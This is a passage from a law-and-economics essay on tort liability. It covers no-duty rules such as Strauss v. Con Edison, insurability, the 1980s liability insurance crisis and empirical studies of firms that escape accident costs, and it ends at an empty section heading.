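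This gives defenders of no-duty rules a good argument. When liability would be crushing, a court can refuse some claims without making the firm less careful. Higginbotham's point in the chemical spill case, that the threat of damages eventually loses its effect, also holds for a firm that cannot pay them. But the argument only justifies refusing claims beyond what the firm can pay. In *Strauss* the court barred every stranger's claim without establishing how much Con Edison could pay. A rule for a whole category of claims may also cover smaller accidents, and the firm with $400 million could pay in full for a $300 million accident.

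### What is lost when a firm fails

Bankruptcy can also destroy wealth that would otherwise have gone to victims or stayed with the owners. Suppose the firm with $2 billion is worth that much only as a working business. If it broke up, its staff would leave and its specialised equipment would sell cheaply, so victims would collect $1.4 billion and the other $600 million would be lost. With a yearly disaster risk of 1 per cent, that is an expected loss of $6 million a year, more than half the cost of precaution A.

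Limiting damages to $1.3 billion would avoid this loss. The firm would survive and still buy A, and victims would receive only $100 million less. So there is an economic case for keeping damages below the level that would ruin the firm, provided that the remaining liability is still large.

Customers would also suffer if they lost a service they cannot go without, such as electricity. But American bankruptcy law lets a company keep operating while it reorganises and deals with its debts, and a utility's power lines are still there when its shareholders have lost everything. Service is more at risk when a business consists mainly of skilled staff and customers' trust, since it can lose both quickly.

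### Too little money for too many victims

In *Tort Law in a World of Scarce Compensatory Resources*, Geistfeld argues that a shortage of money to pay victims has always shaped the duty of care. Courts do not let a jury consider a particular defendant's wealth or insurance when deciding whether he was careless. But a duty covers a whole category of people, so Geistfeld thinks a judge can properly consider how much it would burden an ordinary member of that category. The burden is lighter in a rich society, where people can insure against liability and go bankrupt without going to prison.

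Geistfeld argues that nineteenth-century courts so often refused liability because people were generally poor and could go to prison if they could not pay damages, as was still possible in many American states in the early twentieth century. He rejects the usual explanation that judges were subsidising new industries. As incomes grew, insurance spread and debtors' prisons closed, courts had less reason to refuse a duty and widened it. His history is more convincing for individuals than for companies, which could not go to prison. By his own account, the burden of liability had fallen a long way by the time of *Strauss*.

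Geistfeld defends modern law's general bar on claims for pure economic loss and for distress alone as a way to give physical harm priority. He cites a study estimating that each American death from COVID left about nine close relatives grieving. If everyone who suffers distress or loses money because of somebody else's injury could sue, he reckons that there would routinely be at least ten times as many claimants, the defendant's money would run out, and people with physical injuries would get less. Ten times as many claimants would not necessarily mean ten times the damages, but the worry is reasonable when the defendant cannot pay everyone.

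A court could also let everyone sue but pay claims for physical harm before other claims. The table compares the three approaches for the $5 billion disaster, which causes $1.5 billion in injury and property damage and $3.5 billion in lost income. It assumes strict liability and ignores legal costs and any value lost in bankruptcy.

| Firm's assets | Rule | Paid for injury and property damage | Paid for lost income | Precautions the firm buys |
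|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | All claims share equally | $0.6 billion | $1.4 billion | A |
| $2 billion | No claims for lost income | $1.5 billion | None | A |
| $2 billion | Physical harm paid first | $1.5 billion | $0.5 billion | A |
| $4 billion | All claims share equally | $1.2 billion | $2.8 billion | A and B |
| $4 billion | No claims for lost income | $1.5 billion | None | A |
| $4 billion | Physical harm paid first | $1.5 billion | $2.5 billion | A and B |

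Barring lost-income claims protects the injured, but it makes the richer firm five times as likely to cause a disaster. Paying claims for physical harm first protects the injured equally well and keeps both precautions. But courts must then process many more claims, and some of the lost income may be other firms' gain.

Geistfeld's reasoning supports the gas leak ruling much better than it supports *Strauss*. A court trying to save scarce money for the worst injured would not have let a grocery chain collect for lost business while rejecting Julius Strauss's claim.

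### Whether duties should follow insurance

In *The Glaring Gap in Tort Theory* (2024), Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argue that theorists have neglected liability insurance, which pays the damages that a policyholder owes to others. They estimate that it pays about 85 per cent of all the costs of accident law, according to Anthony Sebok's review in the online journal Jotwell. They link the growth of this insurance to the spread of strict liability for defective products and to the end of immunities that had protected charities, governments and family members.

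Sebok doubts that the evidence shows insurance widened accident law. Liability insurers have campaigned to restrict that law for at least forty years, which is hard to reconcile with the claim. He adds that even a judge who believes an insurer will pay needs a reason to think the victim deserves the money.

Abraham and Sharkey want courts to consider insurance openly when they decide what the law should be. Geistfeld thinks judges can already do so on principle, because insurance makes a duty less burdensome for the people who owe it. Either view could help a defendant seeking a no-duty rule, because if available insurance is a reason to widen a duty, a lack of insurance might be a reason to narrow it.

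*What is Insurance for Tort Law?*, a reply to Abraham and Sharkey, accepts only the first half of that reasoning. It argues that an existing insurance market can support a new duty, because it means victims will be paid. But judges should not refuse liability because they predict that nobody could insure it, or that it would upset an existing market. Insurers regularly cover risks they cannot measure well, and if they can't reliably predict what will prove insurable, courts are unlikely to do better. The evidence on whether wider liability has driven insurers away comes mostly from the American insurance crisis of the 1980s.

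### When a risk can be insured

An insurer can usually offer affordable cover if it has:

- many policyholders whose losses happen independently of each other
- a rough idea of how likely losses are and how large they could be
- some way to limit moral hazard, the weaker incentive to avoid a loss that someone else will bear
- enough capital to pay for a bad year

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 drivers, each with a 1 per cent chance of a $100,000 claim in a given year. It expects 100 claims, costing $10 million, and in about 19 years out of 20 it will receive between 80 and 120. Some spare capital will cover the bad years. If it instead covers one firm with a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $5 billion of harm, the expected cost is $50 million a year, but the insurer needs almost $5 billion available. If investors want an extra 2 per cent a year for putting that money at risk, the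 premium rises to about $150 million, three times the expected loss.

Mass harms such as blackouts violate the first condition because they produce many claims at once. An insurer can reduce this problem by covering utilities in different regions, which seldom fail on the same day. This doesn't work if one fault in shared software can disable all its policyholders together. The second condition is hard to meet when disasters are rare or a technology is new. The fourth is hard to meet when harms are very large, since few insurers can cover billions of dollars in losses under one policy.

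Moral hazard need not be worse for mass harms, because an insurer with more at stake has more reason to inspect. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists ways to control moral hazard, including deductibles, premiums that reflect each firm's risk, monitoring, and refusing cover to firms that ignore safety standards. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though he also cites critics' examples of insurers that charged too little to win business or encouraged box-ticking.

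Insurers usually deal with very large risks by limiting what a policy pays. A firm that could cause $5 billion of harm might buy $500 million of cover. Such a limit answers much of Higginbotham's objection that an insurer could hardly price a shipowner's liability to everyone on the river, because the insurer knows the most it can lose even if nobody knows how many people will sue.

The insurance market may be small because firms with limited assets don't want cover, so a lack of insurance also does not prove that a risk is uninsurable. Shavell showed that judgment-proof firms have little reason to buy much insurance. If the firm with $2 billion in assets bought a $5 billion policy, three-fifths of its premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on victims.

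### Insuring the victims instead

Victims can insure themselves against harm, whoever causes it. Higginbotham and Breyer thought this was a cheaper way to protect businesses from lost profits. Geistfeld makes a similar point about medical bills. In 2020, 92 per cent of Americans had health insurance, and they would need it for illness even if every injurer paid in full. A consumer who also pays for a manufacturer's liability through higher prices is buying some of the same cover twice. The two insurers may then need a separate legal action to decide which one pays.

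Geistfeld's *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, whose abstract Robinette published on a law blog, applies this to AI. Geistfeld warns that strict liability for companies that distribute AI could raise the total cost of insurance by more than the extra safety is worth. The argument depends on victims paying for the liability through higher prices, so it is weaker for strangers, who may buy nothing from the company.

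Relying on victims' insurance also gives the injurer no reason to take care. A household's insurer can raise the household's premium after a blackout, but it can't make the utility train its control-room staff better. The insurer could restore some of the incentive by suing the utility to recover what it paid the household. But an insurer normally takes over only the rights its policyholder had, so if the victim had no claim under *Strauss*, neither does the insurer. Insurance also leaves some losses uncovered, because some people have health insurance but no cover for lost wages, and others have no insurance at all.

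### Ways to keep part of the incentive

A cap on damages can prevent ruin while leaving a firm with a lot to lose. The $1.3 billion cap worked for the firm with $2 billion because it was above the threshold for precaution A and low enough for the firm to survive. The same cap would be a mistake for a firm with $10 billion, which would buy both precautions if it faced all the claims but only A under the cap. A legislature would have to set the cap according to each firm's assets, which would give firms a reason to make their assets look smaller.

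In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) considers two ways to put more money at stake. A minimum-asset rule bars people with too few assets from taking part in an activity. It excludes some people whose activity is worthwhile, so the best minimum is lower than the harm they might do. In Shavell's earlier article, a chemical plant could do several million dollars of harm, but the expected harm to victims was only about $100,000. Requiring $2 million in assets would exclude operators who have less than that but would have been willing to pay the $100,000.

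Under compulsory insurance, a firm needs only enough money to pay the premium. The effect on care depends on whether insurers can observe the firm's precautions. The table shows the yearly cost of precautions plus either expected damages or premiums for the firm with $2 billion in assets in the $5 billion example. It assumes strict liability and premiums equal to expected claims.

| Precautions | No insurance | Full cover, insurer can check precautions | Full cover, insurer cannot check |
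|---|---|---|---|
| None | $40 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| A | $30 million | $60 million | $110 million |
| A and B | $44 million | $50 million | $140 million |

Without insurance, the firm buys only A. With insurance, it buys both A and B if the insurer can check what it has bought, because B reduces its premium by $40 million. If the insurer cannot check, the firm buys neither, because its premium is $100 million whatever it does. In that case, compulsory insurance would double the risk of disaster, though the premium might persuade a firm to give up an activity whose risks outweigh its benefits.

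Shavell concludes that the best insurance requirement is better than the best asset requirement when insurers can observe how much care a firm takes, but may be worse when they cannot. Both requirements are more useful when the victims are strangers to the firm. He thinks they tend to be undesirable when the only victims are the firm's own customers, who can take the risk into account when they buy.

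Both precautions become worthwhile once a firm's assets and insurance together exceed $3.75 billion. The firm with $2 billion would therefore need about another $2 billion of cover, as long as insurers could check its precautions. A government need not require $5 billion of cover, which insurers might refuse to sell. Shavell also suggests making parent companies liable for their subsidiaries, regulating safety directly, and using the criminal law against people who have too little money to fear damages.

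Giving bodily injury claims priority in bankruptcy works well alongside any of these measures. As Geistfeld notes, accident victims rank behind lenders with security over a bankrupt company's assets. A company that borrows heavily against its plant can therefore leave very little for the people it injures. Moving victims ahead of those lenders would give them a reason to check the company's safety before lending.

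Most of these reforms need a legislature, because a judge hearing a claim like Strauss's cannot order a utility to buy insurance or change who gets paid first in bankruptcy. But a judge can decide which losses a duty covers, and can let injured strangers sue while refusing claims for lost profits. That would keep more of the utility's incentive to take care than barring all strangers from suing, and it would direct scarce money to the people who were physically hurt.

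## The liability insurance crisis of the 1980s as evidence of crushing liability

In 1985 and 1986, many American businesses, doctors and town governments found that liability insurance had become far more expensive or that nobody would sell it to them. People who want courts to limit liability often cite this crisis as proof that damages can grow until they crush useful activities. The crisis is a better test of that fear than *Strauss* because insurers, officials and economists published a good deal of evidence about it and argued over its cause, whereas Con Edison never had to show that the claims would ruin it.

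### From cheap cover to no cover

Liability insurance was cheap and easy to buy in the early 1980s. Abraham recounts in *Making Sense of the Liability Insurance Crisis* (1987) that insurers held commercial premiums level through years of double-digit inflation. The market tightened late in 1984, and premiums rose steeply in 1985 and 1986. In some states in 1986, nurse-midwives, day-care centres, bars, company directors and some obstetricians could not buy cover at any price for months at a time.

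Others paid more for less cover. Priest reports in *Puzzles of the Tort Crisis* (1987) that the city of Mississauga, Ontario, paid double its old premium for $7 million of cover, down from $15 million. That is more than four times as much per dollar of cover, though this slightly overstates the increase, because the first few million dollars of a policy are the most likely to be needed. Insurers cut the cover of Hartford, Connecticut, from $31 million to $4 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce told a Senate committee in February 1986 that a fifth of its members had been unable to renew their liability insurance, and that over 40 per cent had faced increases of 100 to 500 per cent.

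Half of the California firms in a state commission's survey had raised their prices to pay for liability insurance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Asks Reforms to End Crisis in Insurance* (1986). New York City's schools removed diving boards, and Priest cites a survey of the 500 largest American corporations in which a quarter reported withdrawing products or services because of growing liability. Many of those reporting these effects were also seeking government help. Cohen and Whiteman's briefing for Congress, *The Liability Insurance Crisis* (1987), describes requests from a wide range of businesses, professionals and municipalities. But the shortage was real, and even the insurers' critics accepted that cover had become scarce.

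### The federal diagnosis

The Tort Policy Working Group's *An Update on the Liability Crisis* (1987) was the second of two reports by senior Reagan administration officials from eleven federal agencies. The first, in February 1986, had documented the insurance shortage and recommended eight changes to accident law. For the second, economists in the Justice Department's Antitrust Division examined four possible causes: collusion among insurers, bad management combined with falling investment income, state regulation of insurance, and changes in accident law. They rejected the first three as unlikely and concluded that only changes in accident law could be directly responsible, because awards had grown and become harder to predict. Their analysis later appeared separately as *Sources of the "Crisis" in Liability Insurance*.

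The officials relied heavily on jury awards in Cook County, Illinois, and San Francisco. In Cook County, the average malpractice award rose from $52,000 in 1960 to $1,179,000 in 1984, after adjusting for inflation. In San Francisco, the average product liability award rose from $99,000 to $1,105,000. Most of the growth came after 1980, which fits the timing of the crisis.

However, averages like these are a poor guide to what insurers paid, because a few large awards drove them and most claims settle without a jury. Awards of a million dollars or more made up 85 per cent of the money that Cook County juries awarded between 1980 and 1984. The number of lawsuits was also in dispute. Critics who doubted there had been a "litigation explosion" cited a study by the National Center for State Courts. The Working Group replied that the Center had counted car accidents together with other cases, which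 could hide growth in complex ones.

Abraham had better evidence that liability was growing. New York City insured itself, so insurers' pricing could not affect what it paid, yet its settlements and judgments rose fivefold between 1978 and 1985. Losses under commercial liability policies rose 130 per cent between 1979 and 1984, while national output rose about 50 per cent.

But growing liability does not by itself explain why premiums were flat until 1984 and then jumped. Schuck (1988) noted that many scholars thought liability had been expanding since at least the late nineteenth century. Such a long trend cannot account for a shortage that began within a few months.

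### How an insurance pool can unravel

Priest agreed with the officials that accident law was to blame, but he thought their account did not explain why insurers were cutting back coverage. Firms that face more liability should want more insurance, so insurers should have been selling more. He attributed the cutback to adverse selection, which occurs when a premium reflects the average risk in a pool and the safest members leave because they are overpaying.

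Suppose an insurer cannot tell which of five firms are riskier, so it charges each the average of their expected claims. Each firm will pay up to 30 per cent more than its own expected claims to transfer the risk to the insurer.

| Firm's expected claims | Most it will pay | At a premium of $30,000 | At $40,000 | At $45,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $13,000 | Leaves | – | – |
| $20,000 | $26,000 | Leaves | – | – |
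| $30,000 | $39,000 | Stays | Leaves | – |
| $40,000 | $52,000 | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| $50,000 | $65,000 | Stays | Stays | Stays |

Each departure raises the average expected claims of the firms that remain, until only the two riskiest are left. If the firms' expected claims had run from $26,000 to $34,000, the premium would still have been $30,000, but all five would have stayed. Doubling every firm's expected claims would not change which firms stay, because the premium and the amount each firm is willing to pay would both double. So on Priest's theory, a wider spread of risks within the pool causes the damage, and larger awards alone would not.

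Priest thought accident law had widened the spread of risks by making manufacturers insure their customers. A driver's own insurer can ask about age, mileage and past accidents, but a car maker that must compensate injured drivers adds the same amount to the price for everybody, so careful drivers pay for reckless ones. He also estimated that liability gives people 2.6 times as much cover as they would choose to buy, and that it costs roughly three to six times as much to administer as insurance people buy themselves.

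Priest pointed out that doctors in the same specialty were forming their own small insurance groups, as low-risk members of a failing pool would. Insurers were also raising deductibles, the part of a loss that the policyholder bears, and excluding particular hazards, which makes a policy more attractive to safer customers. Both facts fit his theory, but an insurer simply short of capital would also have narrowed its policies, and its customers would also have looked elsewhere. He did not measure how much risk varied among the members of any pool before and after the law changed.

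If the law had made the pools unworkable, as his theory held, cover should have stayed scarce until the law changed back. Other theories did not predict this. In 1987 he called the changes in insured activity long-term and perhaps permanent. He thought insurers were offering cover more readily only because their customers had dropped risky activities and accepted narrower policies. Insurers narrowed policies partly by replacing occurrence policies with claims-made policies. If a worker breathes in a chemical in 1986 and falls ill in 2000, the factory's 1986 occurrence policy pays. A claims-made policy covers only claims made while it is in force, so the factory needs a policy in 2000 that still covers the chemical.

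Priest described the switch to claims-made policies as universal, but Abraham reported serious opposition to it. American businesses still generally buy occurrence cover for everyday liability. Nurse-midwives and day-care centres were also finding insurers again by 1987. Priest was more accurate about pollution, which standard business policies still largely exclude.

### Insurers short of capital

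Ralph Winter, an economist, set out a different theory in *The Liability Crisis and the Dynamics of Competitive Insurance Markets* (1988). An insurer needs capital to pay claims when premiums fall short, so it can sell insurance only up to a multiple of that capital. Suppose an insurer has $100 million in capital and can sell policies worth $200 million in premiums. It then discovers that policies it sold years ago will cost $30 million more than it expected. With $70 million left, it can sell only $140 million, so it raises prices and turns customers away. New investors would be slow to replace the lost capital, because they can't tell whether their money would have to cover further losses on the old policies. The insurer therefore rebuilds its capital from profits, which takes a year or more.

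If Winter is right, prices should jump soon after insurers lose capital and ease once profits return, even if courts change nothing. The crisis largely followed that pattern. The Working Group reported that insurers' profits in 1986 were much better than in 1984 and 1985, and about equal to their ten-year average. By March 1987 coverage was much easier to find and premiums had stopped rising, though they remained much higher than before the crisis. Commercial liability insurance then became cheaper for much of the 1990s, even though accident law had not returned to its 1950s form.

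A shortage of reinsurance worsened the crisis. Reinsurers sell insurance to insurers, which lets an insurer take on more business than its own capital could support. European reinsurers cut back their American cover late in 1984. Abraham thinks they were worried about American courts but were also reacting to the strong dollar. In the mid-1960s the pound was worth $2.80, so a London reinsurer needed £10,000 to pay a $28,000 claim. In February 1985 the pound was worth about $1.05, and the same claim took nearly £27,000, an increase caused by the exchange rate rather than the courts.

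The capital-shortage theory does less to explain why some kinds of insurance suffered so much more than others. Commercial general liability and malpractice brought in 13 per cent of insurers' premiums in 1986 but caused 33 per cent of their underwriting losses (losses before investment income). A capital shortage should have affected every type of policy, and unpredictable ones most, because they tie up more capital per dollar of premium. But this doesn't explain why liability was so unpredictable. *Availability Crises in Insurance Markets* finds that the theory explains much about these crises but is incomplete, and adds the effect of buyers knowing more about their risks than insurers do.

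Winter's theory also doesn't explain what used up insurers' capital. Unexpectedly large awards could have done so, in which case accident law caused the initial losses and the capital market turned them into a crisis.

### Liabilities that insurers could not predict

Abraham compared the popular explanations and concluded that none was enough alone. He thought the most plausible reason the increases were so large and sudden was that insurers had lost confidence in their forecasts and added a charge for the unknown. Some courts had held manufacturers liable for failing to warn of dangers nobody could have known about at the time. Others had awarded the cost of medical check-ups to people exposed to a hazard but not ill. Several had read policies to cover pollution that insurers thought they had excluded. Most of these rulings came from a few courts, but an insurer selling occurrence cover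 had to guess how widely other courts would follow them over the coming decades.

This explanation fits the problems insurers had with pollution and latent disease very well, but some lines of insurance that lost cover did not have such long-delayed claims. Abraham also admitted that nobody could verify the explanation without psychoanalysing the people who set the rates.

### Interest rates, underpricing and collusion

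Consumer groups mostly blamed the insurers. When interest rates were high, an insurer could lose money on its policies and still profit by investing the premiums before it had to pay claims. Consumer Watchdog, a group that campaigns against the industry, quotes a spokesperson for insurance agents who said it was tempting to collect money at 21 per cent interest "and worry about the losses later". A Washington state task force concluded that insurers' poor management was mostly to blame.

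Abraham worked out how much of the rise in premiums interest rates could explain. Suppose a claim will cost $1,000 in eight years. An insurer whose investments grow 5 per cent a year faster than claims costs needs only $677 today. If that advantage disappears, it needs the full $1,000, an increase of 48 per cent. He therefore concluded that interest rates could explain increases of up to about 50 per cent for malpractice and product liability, where claims take years to pay, and less for other kinds of insurance. Many customers' premiums rose by much more.

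But that calculation assumes insurers had been charging enough. If competition had pushed the premium 20 per cent below cost, to $541, returning to $1,000 would be an 85 per cent increase. If the expected claim also grew by 30 per cent, the increase would be 140 per cent. Moderate changes in interest rates, competition and liability can therefore multiply into a very large rise, which the Antitrust Division was likely to miss because it judged each cause separately. *The Dimensions of the Product Liability Crisis* (1991), which argues that the crisis was real and not invented by the industry, also finds that high interest rates had temporarily muted the effect of growing litigation. Rising liability may explain much of the increase in premiums, while interest rates may explain much of its timing.

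The evidence for a price-fixing cartel is weaker. Federal law largely exempts insurers from the antitrust laws, which made people suspicious. But Abraham notes that the industry had many competitors and had been fighting for customers a few years earlier. A cartel would also want to sell at a high price, not refuse to sell. He allows that an insurer with 90 per cent of a small state's malpractice business could have exploited the panic. A group of states later made a different accusation, that insurers and reinsurers had agreed to narrow the terms of standard policies, and in 1993 the Supreme Court let part of their suit proceed.

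### Products that disappeared

In *What liability crisis?*, Croley and Hanson (1991) dispute the assumption behind most of this debate, that rising liability was itself a problem. The accident model gives their position some support. Priest observed that injury rates were falling while payments rose, and took this as a sign that liability was serving as ordinary insurance, but it also means that injurers were paying for a larger share of the harm. The payment totals do not show whether New York City's fivefold increase improved its incentives, as a rise from 10 to 50 per cent of the harm it negligently caused would have, or went much too far, as a rise from 50 to 250 per cent would have.

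Product withdrawals are just as ambiguous. Suppose a product is worth $100 to its buyer, costs $90 to make and does $6 of expected harm, so society gains $4 from it. The Working Group cited data from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, showing that victims received 43 per cent of the money spent on lawsuits other than car accident cases. At that rate, paying victims $6 would cost about $14, and the firm would drop the product. If the product did $12 of harm, society would be better off without it, and the firm would drop it too. A count of withdrawals doesn't distinguish between the two cases. Showing that liability had become excessive would have required comparing the value of the withdrawn diving boards and ladders with the injuries they caused.

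### Whether the reforms lowered premiums

More than two-thirds of the states passed tort reforms in 1986. The Congressional Budget Office (2004) lists the main types as caps on damages for pain and suffering, limits on punitive damages, limits on joint and several liability, and changes to the collateral-source rule, under which victims can claim for bills that their own insurance has already paid. Joint and several liability particularly worried cities. If a city is 10 per cent to blame for a $10 million accident and a penniless driver is to blame for the rest, the city may have to pay the whole $10 million. If each party were liable only for its share, the city would pay $1 million. California's voters restricted joint and several liability in June 1986, with 62 per cent in favour. Washington State also restricted it that year, though its own task force had mostly blamed the insurers.

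These reforms probably did not end the crisis, because cover became easier to find too soon for them to be the cause. The Working Group itself said that reforms take time to affect insurance. But it argued that they work eventually, and compared California, which had strictly limited malpractice claims in 1975, with New York and Florida. Between 1980 and 1985, premiums for obstetricians and neurosurgeons rose two to three times as fast in New York and Florida as in California.

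That comparison is suggestive, but it covers only three states, which differed in many other ways. California's later experience is even harder to interpret, because voters then approved Proposition 103. *The Property-Liability Insurance Industry* describes how the measure ordered a 20 per cent cut in most insurance rates and gave the state control over future rates. States also tend to pass reforms when premiums are near their peak and would soon fall even without reform.

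The Congressional Budget Office reviewed the major studies that tried to deal with such problems. Their most consistent finding was that caps on damages reduced the number of lawsuits, the size of awards and the cost of insurance. The office advised caution because the data were limited and the effects of different reforms were hard to separate. The studies are fair evidence that capping damages makes insurance somewhat cheaper, which limiting what insurers must pay is almost certain to do eventually. But the saving alone does not show whether the lost deterrence and compensation were worth more.

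Malpractice premiums jumped again in the early 2000s, in much the same way. In 2003 the federal General Accounting Office found that growing claims losses were the largest cause, but falling investment income, more expensive reinsurance and earlier price competition also contributed. Bernard Black and colleagues examined Texas malpractice claims from 1988 to 2002 and found that the rate of large paid claims and the amounts paid were fairly stable, even though premiums had risen steeply.

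An earlier insurance scare had the same features. *Products Liability* (1977), an article in the magazine Regulation, describes dissatisfaction over insurance for makers of ladders and machine tools, but adds that news of rate increases and business failures was sometimes exaggerated. Concern was greatest in states such as California, where the law had changed most. Changes in the law seem to matter, but insurance shortages come and go much faster than the law changes.

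### Lost cover and the duty to strangers

*Strauss* and the rulings on the Mississippi chemical spill and the Boston Harbor oil spill all date from 1985, when premiums were rising steeply. The insurance crisis does not clearly vindicate them, because a rule like the one in *Strauss* would have done little for the people who lost their cover. The most likely claimants against day-care centres and obstetricians are the children and patients in their care, who could still sue under a rule that barred only strangers. Bars, polluters and some cities had more to fear from strangers' claims.

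The types of liability that alarmed insurers were also unlike liability for a blackout. Someone who breaks a leg in a blackout knows it at once, and New York's three-year deadline soon bars new claims. An insurer can limit what its policy pays and know within a few years roughly what the disaster will cost. Asbestos fibres that workers carried home before 1970 are a much better example of an uninsurable risk, because the illnesses appeared decades later. The crisis therefore supports the Arizona ruling that the employer owed no duty over those fibres more than it supports *Strauss*. Even in the asbestos case, a court worried about liability for unknown dangers could still hold an employer responsible for dangers it knew of and ignored.

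Most of the states' reforms left the duty of care alone and limited how much a defendant paid. Priest's own remedy, a return to negligence, would also have left duties in place and only kept courts from using accident law as insurance against injuries that nobody could have prevented. It would still have allowed a claim that a utility's gross negligence caused a blackout. Abraham was more willing to consider limits on liability to stabilize the insurance market, but he thought they would last only if victims had another source of compensation, such as better health and disability insurance or special funds. Congress created one such fund for childhood vaccines in 1986.

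Courts already treat a lack of insurance as a reason against liability, as Abraham and Sharkey (2024) document. The 1980s show the danger of relying on that reason. In 1986 no nurse-midwife could buy cover, but insurers were selling it again within about a year. A judge who had refused patients a duty because of the shortage would have turned a temporary problem into a lasting rule. The same caution applies to the AI exclusions that some insurers have started to write into their policies. If cover for a risk is still missing after insurers have rebuilt their capital, as happened with pollution, a court has better grounds for thinking the problem lies in the risk itself. Even then, denying a duty would shift the risk to victims without reducing it, and their own insurers might find it just as hard to price.

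## Statistical studies of firms that do not bear the full cost of accidents

Economists can test whether firms take less care when somebody else pays for their accidents, but nobody appears to have isolated the effect of a no-duty ruling. Courts seldom issue such rulings, and city-wide blackouts are too rare to compare their frequency before and after one. The closest substitutes are studies of firms that escaped part of the cost because they were small or because the law protected their owners, and studies of states that capped damages. A few economists have also studied what happened when governments made firms bear costs they had been escaping.

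### A ruling that protected parent companies

The closest parallel to *Strauss* is *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), a Supreme Court ruling about toxic waste. Under a 1980 federal law known as Superfund, the Environmental Protection Agency can make the companies responsible for a contaminated site pay to clean it up, at an average cost of $43 million for sites on its priority list. Because a subsidiary may be unable to pay that much, some federal appeals courts had held the parent company liable if it controlled the subsidiary or could have, while others took a narrower view. The Supreme Court ruled that a parent is liable as the operator of a site only if it ran the polluting facility itself.

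Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared plants in regions where the ruling gave parents new protection with plants in regions where parents already had it. Their data covered 6,953 parent companies with about three subsidiary plants each. They controlled for changes that affected all of a parent's plants or all users of a chemical. Over the next five years, the newly protected plants put 5 to 9 per cent more toxic waste into the ground, relative to the others, and made 15 to 17 per cent fewer pollution-reducing changes to equipment and production processes.

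These results fit the accident model well. The increase was concentrated in subsidiaries close to insolvency, where a parent's liability would have mattered. Investors seem to have expected the savings, since shares in the most exposed parents rose by about 1 per cent around the time of the Supreme Court argument. But output and employment barely changed, so there is no sign that lower liability increased the scale of the activity. Akey and Appel suggest that this is because the costs of preventing and cleaning up ground pollution are often fixed, so they do not affect the cost of making one more unit.

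An effect of 5 to 9 per cent is modest, but the ruling removed only the parent's liability for what an insolvent subsidiary could not pay. A ruling that barred every stranger's claim could have a larger effect. However, the study measures pounds of waste rather than the harm it did. The comparison would also overstate the total increase if companies responded by moving waste from plants in one region to those in the other.

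Another study of chemical companies found a much larger figure. Each additional layer of companies between parent and plant was associated with 39 per cent higher toxic emissions, according to the Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries*. The layers may not have caused the pollution, because companies choose their own structures, and those with dirtier plants have more reason to add layers.

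### Small firms in dangerous trades

Companies can also escape liability by leaving dangerous work to firms that are too small to pay damages. *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards* (Ringleb and Wiggins, 1990) studied the entry of small firms into the American economy between 1967 and 1980, when liability for hazards such as workplace carcinogens became tougher. A worker exposed to a carcinogen may not fall ill for decades, and by then a small employer may have closed. The paper linked the change in liability to substantial changes in how fast small corporations entered risky industries, and concluded that large companies were probably spinning off their hazardous work.

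This finding complicates the case for wide liability, because it suggests that making companies pay for harm can shift dangerous work to firms that will never pay. But the study counted firms, not injuries, and its evidence on spin-offs was indirect. Small firms may also have entered those industries for other reasons, such as new technology.

Many states have their own versions of Superfund, some imposing strict liability on polluters and others requiring proof of negligence. In *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, Alberini and Austin (2002) studied pollution releases in each state from 1987 to 1995 and found that strict liability made accidental releases less frequent and less severe.

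However, Austin and Alberini (2001) state in an earlier version of the study that the result holds only if the statistical model treats the choice of law and the number of releases as influencing each other. This approach makes sense because a state with many spills is more likely to adopt a strict law, so a simple comparison could make strict liability look useless or even harmful. The study's main weakness is that this correction is reliable only if its assumptions about why states chose their laws are right.

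The effect also varied with firm size. In states with strict liability, smaller firms were associated with more releases, which may mean they had specialised in riskier processes. That fits Shavell's finding that limited assets weaken strict liability more than they weaken negligence. But Alberini and Austin did not find that strict liability had necessarily increased the number of small firms, which conflicts with Ringleb and Wiggins's account. The difference may be due to the type of hazard, since chemical spills are usually discovered much sooner than occupational cancers, leaving a small firm less time to disappear before claims arrive.

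### Texas oil producers that had to post bonds

The best evidence comes from a law that made small firms bear more of the cost of accidents. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019) examines a 2001 Texas law that required every oil and gas producer to post a bond. Most producers bought one from an insurer, which promised to pay the state up to a fixed sum if the producer went out of business and left environmental damage behind. The insurer could then pursue the producer for the money, so it had reason to charge risky firms more.

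As Boomhower explains in his doctoral thesis, *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets* (2015), an earlier Texas law had let producers with a clean record pay $100 a year instead of posting a bond. The 2001 law removed that option. A low-risk producer with five wells of average depth might then pay $330 a year for its bond, while a high-risk one might pay $2,475 and also have to put up collateral.

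Each producer had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence, starting in March 2002. The regulator assigned the renewal months, so firms that renewed in February were much like those that renewed in March, except that only the March firms needed a bond. Boomhower compared the two groups and found that the requirement raised the share of firms leaving the industry by about 5 to 7 percentage points, from a normal rate of about 10 per cent. The table, which uses figures from Boomhower's online appendix, shows the percentage of long-established producers that left in each year from March to February.

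| Size of producer | 2001, before the requirement | 2002, as it took effect | 2003, after it took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5 | 28.3 | 8.4 |
| Second fifth | 9.9 | 22.1 | 6.6 |
| Middle fifth | 8.2 | 13.5 | 5.3 |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4 | 9.2 | 4.7 |
| Largest fifth | 7.0 | 7.1 | 4.3 |

The firms that left were the ones economists would expect to take too little care. In the thesis, Boomhower found that they had broken environmental rules 42 per cent more often per well than the firms that stayed. Plugging all their wells would have cost more than twice their annual revenue for 22 per cent of the firms that left, compared with 9.5 per cent of those that stayed.

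The departures did not shut down much useful production. Small producers that stayed in business cut output by about 5 per cent, but larger firms with better environmental records took over most of the production that small firms gave up. Some high-cost production stopped, and Boomhower thinks its cost to society may have exceeded its value. This partly answers the fear that liability shuts down useful activities, although it depends on another firm being able to take over the well.

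### What happened to the environmental damage

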